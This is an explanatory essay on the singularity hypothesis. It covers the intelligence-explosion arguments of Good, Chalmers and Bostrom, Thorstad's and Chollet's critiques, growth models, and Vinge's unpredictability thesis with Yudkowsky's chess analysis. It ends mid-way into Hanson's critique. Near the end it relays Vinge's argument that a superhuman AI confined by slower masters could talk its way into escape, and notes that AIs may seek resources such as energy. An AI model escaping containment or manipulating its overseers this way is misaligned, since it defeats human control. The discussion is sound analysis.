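# The singularity hypothesis and the claim that artificial general intelligence will make human actions and predictions irrelevant

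## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is the idea that artificial intelligence able to improve AI will set off a runaway rise in machine capability, after which people can neither foresee events nor do much to affect them. The word "singularity" for such a turning point goes back to *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, who did early work on the theory of computing machines. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was speeding up and changing human life, which seemed to be leading to a singularity in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue."

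The wording is Ulam's own summary, written after von Neumann's death, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. Ulam used the phrase "essential singularity", which in mathematics is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. He does not say whether the two men meant the technical sense. If they did, they had in mind a point where extrapolation fails, rather than a quantity that grows without limit. Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the war itself, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but he was wrong.

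In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the "singularity". The word has since gained many meanings, and *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine. Some writers mean only that technology keeps accelerating. Others mean a point beyond which prediction fails, or a change in the form of social organisation, such as machines succeeding humanity. A few mean the point at which progress stops accelerating and begins to slow.

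In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted singularity talk into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon (unpredictability) and the intelligence explosion. The three support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast conflicts with the event horizon view that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. It also conflicts with the intelligence explosion view that smarter minds will do research faster, because progress would then be faster than Moore's law predicts.

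### Four claims that can come apart

People still run these ideas together, so it helps to take the hypothesis to pieces. It contains four claims:

- An intelligence explosion will happen: AI that improves AI will produce a rapid, accelerating rise in capability.
- The explosion is near, meaning a few years away or already under way.
- Nobody can predict what the world will be like afterwards.
- Human choices will stop mattering to how things turn out.

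Whether a singularity will happen, whether it is near, whether people can predict its results, and whether their actions matter are separate questions. The same is true of an avalanche above a village. The slope may be certain to slide one day but hold for another thirty winters. It may be about to slide tonight, along a path that engineers have mapped from earlier slides, so the result is quite predictable. Villagers who know that path but have no road out can predict the avalanche, but nothing they do will help. If nobody can tell where the snow will go, the villagers can still leave, put up barriers, or bring the snow down early in small controlled slides, so their actions matter a great deal.

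The claims partly depend on one another. An explosion can be near only if it is going to happen. If people could foresee nothing about the aftermath, they could still change it, but not in a direction they chose. But human choices could stop mattering without an explosion, for example if people handed over one decision after another to machines that improved only slowly.

Of the hypothesis's claims, the older literature addresses human irrelevance least directly. It is not one of Yudkowsky's schools, and the closest of Sandberg's nine meanings is the one in which machines succeed humanity. Ulam's sentence does not assert it either, because human affairs "as we know them" could end, with work, law and science becoming unrecognizable, while people still directed the changes.

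Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a leading AI company, accepts that the singularity is happening but not that it will make human actions irrelevant. In October 2026 he published *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), a lecture he had given to economists and central bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told them that convincing evidence had appeared that year that the singularity was under way, by which he meant AI driving science so fast that people struggle to keep up. He spent much of the lecture on how humanity could share in the benefits, given "proper foresight and restraint", which makes sense only if human choices still matter. His position on prediction is less clear. He quoted Vinge's line about a point where "our models must be discarded", but he also forecast that the whole pace of science will rise in the coming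 years.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least about as well as people can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides the total score equally among ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human cognition. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest points, though these scores are now out of date. Most well-educated adults could not do AI research. AGI is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an intelligence explosion, since a machine might pass this test and contribute little to building its successor, or fail it on memory or perception and still be an excellent AI researcher.

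Superintelligence is a much higher bar: AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. AI might, for example, design faster chips, find a cheaper way to train the next model, or rewrite the software through which a model uses its tools. Writers disagree about how much of the work the AI must do before the term applies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, uses it very broadly, including for cases where people still do almost everything and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) set a stricter requirement for the strong form of the process. A system must get better at improving itself, not merely at its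 tasks, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly done so. People who agree about what a laboratory's AI is doing can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement can occur without an explosion if each round yields a smaller gain than the one before. Zhang and colleagues call recursive self-improvement the mechanism, the intelligence explosion the process, and the singularity the supposed end state.

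They also quote von Neumann on a closely related idea from his work on self-reproducing machines. He proposed a critical size of what he called complication. A machine below it can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above it can build more complex machines, in a process that "can become explosive". He had no exact definition of complication and could not say where the threshold lay.

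### Three shapes of growth

Growth has a shape as well as a speed, and the shape depends on how the increase relates to the size already reached. This distinction is important to the singularity hypothesis, but it is lost when people use "exponential" to mean "fast".

A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount every year, while one that grows exponentially gains the same percentage and so always takes the same time to double. Exponential growth can be very slow. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank balance that earns 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double. Moore's law is also exponential, but with a doubling time of 18 months, and over half a century it multiplied computing capacity roughly ten billion times. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises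 as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

In this table all three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Year | Linear (gains 0.5 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 2 years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the one before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
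| 3.9 | 2.95 | 3.86 | 40 |
| 3.99 | 3.00 | 3.99 | 400 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | no value |

Only the hyperbolic column contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where a quantity becomes infinite. The exponential column grows without limit, but its value is finite on every date.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a thought experiment that matches the hyperbolic numbers. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published it in 1985. In it, AI systems do all the research needed to make computer chips faster, and they run on those chips themselves. When chip speed doubles, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

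A single equation covers all three columns. If A is the quantity, then

dA/dt = k · A^p

where dA/dt is the speed at which A grows and k is a constant. When p is 0, the size of A makes no difference to the speed, and growth is linear. When p is 1, the speed is proportional to A, and growth is exponential. For any p above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. The table's last column has p = 2 and k = ¼, so a quantity twice as large grows four times as fast.

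In year 1 the hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the three. Someone with only the first two years of data, with the usual measurement errors, would struggle to tell which curve the data followed.

Felten, a self-described singularity sceptic, knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity in machine intelligence. He adds that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the second point in a comment under the post. He wrote that the growth rate of world population rose from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so this growth was faster than exponential. He agreed that such a rise cannot go on for ever.

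Felten is probably right that capability won't become literally infinite, but Sandberg found hardly anyone who believes it will. Most people who use hyperbolic models expect the curve to fit for a while and then fail, as chips approach physical limits or something else slows growth. Similarly, an exponential model can fit a growing animal population until food runs short. In these modellers' view, growth must depart from the curve before the date at which the formula gives infinity, but capability could still be very large by then.

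The danger also doesn't depend on the shape of the growth curve. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, if AI made AI research ten times faster without changing the curve's shape, the world would get a decade of progress every year. A measurement can also go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Engineers often rate a machine by the average time between its failures. If the machine stops failing, that figure becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%.

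### Why the question is live in late 2026

For decades people used these words about the future, but in 2026 some of the best-known figures in the industry began to use them about the present. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, collects their statements. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed in July, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its "foothills". Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that they had been running the business on that basis since 1 January. Several of these people sell AI, and they do not all mean the same thing. Stripe's evidence was a surge in new companies and in their revenue, which does not show that machines are improving machines. In October OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers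 on more than 370 open problems in mathematics, which is a more direct sign of what the machines can do. Kahn reports that some mathematicians wondered whether there was any point in carrying on, while others thought it would take people months or years to understand the proofs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that the self-improvement loop was still incomplete in the summer of 2026, with people choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computing infrastructure.

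## The argument of Good and Chalmers, and Thorstad's reply

The self-improvement loop that AI companies are now trying to close is the one that Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He had sketched the mechanism as early as 1959, according to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, but he named it in the later paper. The argument itself takes up only three sentences. In numbered steps, it runs:

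1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

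Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A machine that needed fifty years to design a successor 1% better than itself would satisfy step 3, but the result wouldn't be an explosion. For step 4, Good needs a long series of machines, each much better than the last and each arriving quickly. He also needs the machines to actually use their ability to design better ones.

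Many people who quote Good leave out the proviso in step 5, though the AI researcher François Chollet keeps it in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. The proviso matters here because it makes the outcome depend on what kind of machine people build. Good was more modest about prediction, and wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones and "who am I to guess" on what principles.

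### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill the gap. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. People will build AI.
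2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will eventually exist.

Each step of Chalmers's argument assumes that no "defeater", such as a war or a ban, prevents it. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Someone can therefore accept his argument and still deny that an explosion is near.

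Chalmers offers two reasons for premise 1. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster.

Premise 2 depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make children more intelligent. Copying a brain more accurately isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

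Premise 3 restates Good's step 4, and Chalmers spells out what it requires. The first machine more intelligent than its makers, AI₁, designs AI₂, which designs AI₃, and so on. Intelligence keeps rising along this chain only if each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It would be enough for the thesis to hold for one type of AI over perhaps a hundred rounds of design.

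The argument does not depend on intelligence being a single thing. It requires an ability that helps a system create systems with more of that ability, such as programming, and a link from that ability to something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If programming ability explodes and scientific reasoning rises with it, the world changes just as much, whether or not psychologists conclude that general intelligence is a single thing.

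### What could stop the chain

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that prevents people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. War could wreck the necessary industry, or energy and money could run short. People could also decide not to build such machines, or ban them, and an AI+ might see that creating a successor was not in its interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of will or active prevention. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not block AI, for fear that a foreign power would develop it first. His conclusion therefore depends on human decisions, so it cannot be used to show that those decisions don't matter.

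The chain can also fail even if everyone wants it to continue. Intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level, though Chalmers thinks this unlikely because evolution would have had to stop there by chance. People may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. An explosion in programming ability may bring no gain in the ability to do science or make peace. Each gain may also be smaller than the one before, which Chalmers considers perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles.

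In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Suppose the best human designer scores 100 and builds a machine that scores 110. The table's third column shows the scores that follow in his example, and the columns on either side show the scores if the gains hold steady or shrink more slowly.

| Round | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each round (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | Gain is 10% divided by the round number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, …) |
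|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 | 119.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 155.6 |

If superintelligence means 100 times the human score, a multiple Chalmers uses as an example, then the threshold is 10,000. With a steady 10% gain, the 49th machine passes it. With halving gains, no machine ever gets past about 121.4. In the last column, the score has no ceiling, but it takes about 60 billion billion rounds to pass 10,000.

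Good's step 3 is true in all three histories, because every machine designs a better one, but only one history has anything like an intelligence explosion.

How long the process takes also depends on the length of each round. If each round takes a year, 49 rounds take about half a century, but if each takes a week, they take less than a year. Chalmers uses this point to reply to the worry about shrinking gains. He points out that a machine only modestly cleverer than people but running much faster would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

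In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. Earlier critics had mostly disputed one of these claims, but the mathematics that AI produced in 2026 has made it much harder to deny that machines may come close to the human level. Thorstad doubts that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to put machines as far ahead of people as people are ahead of mice. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and, a little more mildly, "undersupported" in the published version.

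Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude is rare, so he gives it a low probability until someone produces strong evidence for it. This is a reasonable starting point, but the rest of his case still has to show that the evidence is missing or points the other way.

Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy ones are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Computer chips are the closest case to AI. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity in semiconductors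 fell eighteen-fold over the period, and companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on labour and capital. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

I think Thorstad is right that progress gets harder, but his chip example also helps his opponents. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because research effort rose fast enough to make up for the harder problems. In an intelligence explosion, effort would rise by itself, since each generation of AI would supply more and better researchers. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty, a condition economists have stated exactly in models of automated research.

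Thorstad next argues that bottlenecks could limit self-improvement. If a job takes 100 hours and machines cut 90 of them to almost nothing, the other ten hours remain, so the job can go at most ten times faster. Mines, chip factories and power stations all take time to build, and if just one of these steps cannot be sped up much, it slows the whole loop. The arithmetic is sound, but the limit on speed can still be high, and even a tenfold speed-up would be dramatic.

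Physical limits matter more for endless growth than for growth that is large but finite. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that circuits overheat when engineers push too much energy through them. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near them.

### Does intelligence keep pace with hardware?

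Thorstad's last and most original reason is that large gains in hardware may bring much smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues showing that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

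However, the result depends on how improvement is measured. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger player can expect to score about ten times as much as the weaker one, whether both are beginners or both are masters. If a player's rating rises linearly, the ratio of their expected score to a fixed opponent's therefore grows exponentially. Chalmers had already written that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

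Neither side can settle the dispute by choosing a scale that suits it. The relevant ability is designing better AI, and the natural measure is how much sooner the next improvement comes. Thorstad is entitled to ask defenders of the hypothesis for such a measure and for evidence that it keeps rising. But chess ratings aren't evidence against them, because being good at chess doesn't help a program build its successor.

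### Turing and Moore's law as evidence

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He compares Alan Turing with an average human and says that a relatively small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed, the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad calls this the observational argument and makes two objections.

One problem is that the example comes from a single early moment, when the easy discoveries in computing had not yet been made. Research often speeds up at first, so the example cannot show that gains would hold up through many rounds, as the thesis requires.

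The other objection is that Chalmers shifts from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. If the claim is only about design ability, it isn't clear that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or that his machines could design anything. These objections seem to me decisive against the example, but they don't show that the thesis is false.

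The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Thorstad answers it at length. It rests on a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort one more unit of intelligence costs. If an AI does the design work, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence I, the shape of growth depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

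- If it rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and growth is linear.
- If it stays constant, growth is proportional to I and therefore exponential.
- If it falls as 1/I, growth is proportional to I² and therefore hyperbolic.

Bostrom chose the falling case. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18. Those figures come out if human developers keep up a constant effort and the AI begins by contributing exactly as much as they do. Set I = 1 at that moment. The equation is then

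dI/dt = k · (1 + I) · I

where the 1 stands for the human effort, the I beside it for the AI's own, and the last I for falling recalcitrance. With human effort alone, intelligence would double every 18 months, which fixes k at (ln 2)/18 per month. The time taken to reach level I is 18 · log₂(2I/(1 + I)) months. For I = 2 that gives 7.5 months, and as I grows without limit it approaches 18.

The argument depends on the assumption that each improvement makes the next one easier. Bostrom based this assumption on Moore's law. He asked readers to suppose that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that the same effort produced ever larger gains. Thorstad replies that effort was nowhere near constant, as the eighteen-fold fall in productivity shows, and that hardware doubled, not intelligence. Once the increase in effort is taken into account, recalcitrance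 turns out to have been rising, and Bostrom's ratio may not give even exponential growth.

Bostrom gave other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could streamline the first emulated brain, train AI on far more text, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds all three plausible and thinks they would help for a while, but he sees no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, or that an AI might become able to apply its general reasoning to itself. Thorstad says these two suggestions only restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

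### Chollet's objection

Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objected on different grounds. He argued that intelligence is "situational", meaning that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language, and people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. Civilisation, with its books, computers and millions of researchers, builds AI, so one machine with a better brain could no more build its own successor than one person could. In Chollet's view, civilisation has also been improving itself for a long time, and its progress has been roughly linear.

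In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) make a similar distinction between intelligence (an individual's cognitive capacity) and "techne" (a more general ability to solve problems, for example with tools).

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The test he uses most is whether an objection would also prove that humans can't be much cleverer than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, and even the cleverest has never built a rocket, but neither fact shows what humans can do. He also argues that because all humans have nearly the same brain design, the small differences between them don't limit what a machine with a different design could do.

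Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only some of those problems, and they have a lot of structure. A rule that always gives a coin a 73% chance of heads works for one kind of coin, while a rule that learns from earlier flips works for any biased coin, and a person can also spot a repeating pattern. Each handles more situations than the one before, which is enough to make it more general.

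His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go against itself for three days and surpassed what humans had learned about the game. It shows that a machine can sometimes do without a culture's accumulated knowledge. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. A new idea in AI research needs an experiment, which takes time and computing power. Yudkowsky allowed for this, guessing that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers ran no faster, progress might speed up only 50 times. He also broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, though he blamed bureaucracy for that.

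This exchange refutes much of Chollet's case. His claim that research depends on things outside the researcher's head still holds, and it amounts to Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Yudkowsky's figure of 50 is a guess, and so is Chollet's view that brains were never an important constraint.

### A weaker hypothesis

More recent defenders make some concessions. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* assesses how far the philosophers' criticisms succeed and concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable. It keeps the weaker claim that recursive self-improvement may, within a short time, change AI models' abilities enough to matter for safety. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, also separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to support, but they also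 defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model.

This partly answers Thorstad, whose reasons mostly concern growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. If gains shrink after the tenth round of self-improvement, superintelligence may never arrive, but the first ten rounds could still transform the economy or produce dangerous systems.

The weaker hypothesis is easier to believe, but Thorstad, who anticipated this retreat, thinks it also gives less cause for concern. If AI improves more slowly, a single system is less likely to gain control of the world, because rivals have time to compete and people have time to react. That leaves more room for human choices. Less powerful AI is also less able to cause a catastrophe, and a more distant danger gives less reason to act today.

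It also depends on how much extra copies of an AI researcher are worth. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected to its default assumption that research effort rises in proportion to the computing power available to run AI researchers. Copies of one system share the same training and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. The copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that hired more people would have to accept increasingly weak candidates. The reader accepted that a few Avas would help about in proportion to their number, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

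### Which premises are empirical

Much of this debate took place among philosophers, but few of the premises in dispute are philosophical.

| Premise | What kind of claim it is | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Designing machines is an intellectual activity | True by definition | None needed |
| Machines will reach the human level | Empirical | What AI systems can do |
| The method that gets them there can take them further | Empirical | Whether systems keep improving after they match people |
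| Better AI is proportionately better at designing AI | Empirical | The size of the gains over several rounds of AI-led research |
| Each round is quick | Empirical | How long experiments and training take |
| Enough large gains add up to superintelligence | Mathematical, once the size of the gains is known | None needed |
| Nobody stops the process | Empirical, and partly a matter of choice | Laws, company decisions and how people design the systems |

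Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with one example from the early history of computing. Thorstad argued against it with figures from human research on drugs, crops and chips. Neither had measurements of AI doing AI research, which would be the most direct evidence for or against the thesis.

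## Vinge's 1993 prediction that the future would become unpredictable

Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Vernor Vinge thought it very likely, and asked what anyone could know about the world afterwards. He first met this problem as a writer, because an author can't invent the thoughts of a far cleverer character. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge recalls that he planned to follow one of his early stories with a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence, but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

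The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry traces this sense of the word to a short essay that Vinge published in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, whether with silicon or DNA, and that history would then reach a turning point as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. As evidence, he pointed to his fellow science-fiction writers, who had to put a nuclear war before any story set more than a century ahead, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

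### The 1993 argument

Vinge gave the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored. He saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman mind.
- People and computers become so closely linked that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
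- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his date mainly on that trend. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that such things would happen within thirty years.

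The hardware estimates behind the date varied widely. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing those gaps would take 15 and 50 years respectively, putting parity between about 2007 and 2042. Most participants expected parity in ten to forty years.

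Vinge had two reasons for thinking that people would have to discard their models of the future, one of which was speed. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which tests each design by letting animals live or die. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would outpace people by a similar margin, and developments that people had expected in a million years might arrive within a century.

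Vinge's other reason was that superhuman minds might be too different from ours to predict. He called a human-like mind that simply runs faster "weak superhumanity", and doubted that this was the important case. He argued that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would still not arrive at a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind. Such minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, or grow and shrink to fit a problem. Ordinary ideas about death, identity, and good and evil might not apply to them, because those ideas assume separate minds that last.

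Faster progress alone would reduce how far ahead forecasters can see, but it wouldn't make the future completely unpredictable. If they can foresee a hundred years of progress at today's pace, they could see ten years ahead if progress were ten times faster, and about five weeks ahead if it were a thousand times faster. Vinge needs the argument from strangeness to conclude that nobody could foresee the future at all.

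### What a weaker chess player can predict

Yudkowsky calls Vinge's view the "event horizon," after the boundary around a black hole. Light can't escape from inside it, so nobody outside can see in. People also use the phrase for a point of no return. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) uses this second meaning when he quotes Altman's announcement of June 2025: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Read this way, the statement is about whether people can turn back, which is a separate question from Vinge's about whether they can predict the future.

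In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky distinguished two versions of Vinge's view. The modest version is that the future will be far weirder than most science fiction, and the strong version is that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". The strong version is based on an analogy with chess. To know where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move, you would have to play at its level.

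The premise is right, because anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play just as well by making those moves. A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI theory, asked whether someone could work through the program's calculations on paper. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second without stopping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

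The conclusion doesn't follow, because a player who can't name the next move can still know who will win. Elo ratings turn a gap in strength into a forecast. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and a player whose rating is D points higher can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game. If the engine leads by 800 points, the power of ten is 10^(−2), or 0.01, so its expected score is 1/1.01, or 0.99.

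| Engine's rating lead | Engine's expected score per game | Player's expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.1 |

A player rated 800 points below an engine can expect about 98 losses and two draws in 100 games. Suppose the same player can guess the engine's next move correctly half the time. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is then one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. The player can be almost certain of the result despite having almost no chance of predicting the moves that lead to it. The result is hardest to predict when the two sides are equal, and becomes easier to predict as the engine gets stronger.

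Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, and illustrates it with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human playing chess against it writes down how likely each legal move seems. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using those same probabilities. The player has the same expectations about either program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably better than anything the player had thought of if Deep Blue does.

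Vinge's paper contains a prediction of this kind. He imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. He argued that over a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to escape. He doesn't say what the advice would be, and his argument against locking up a superhuman AI doesn't depend on that detail.

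But the chess player's confidence depends on knowing the engine's goal. If the engine had been programmed to lose, its strength would make its defeat more certain. A superhuman AI's goals may be the most uncertain thing about it. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that people who found a well-made alien machine could recognise cables that carry electricity without knowing what the machine was for, because energy is useful for almost any purpose. This reasoning helps to predict what an AI will try to acquire, but it is much less useful for predicting what the AI will do with it.

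Chess also has a fixed board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. An AI that acts in the wider world has no such boundary. Chess is therefore a counterexample to the rule that nobody can predict a cleverer mind, but we can't infer from it how much people could predict about a superintelligence.

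### Hanson's critique

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on a mailing list. Hanson collected the results as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge's critics in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, but these critics mostly attacked his claim that nobody could know what would follow.

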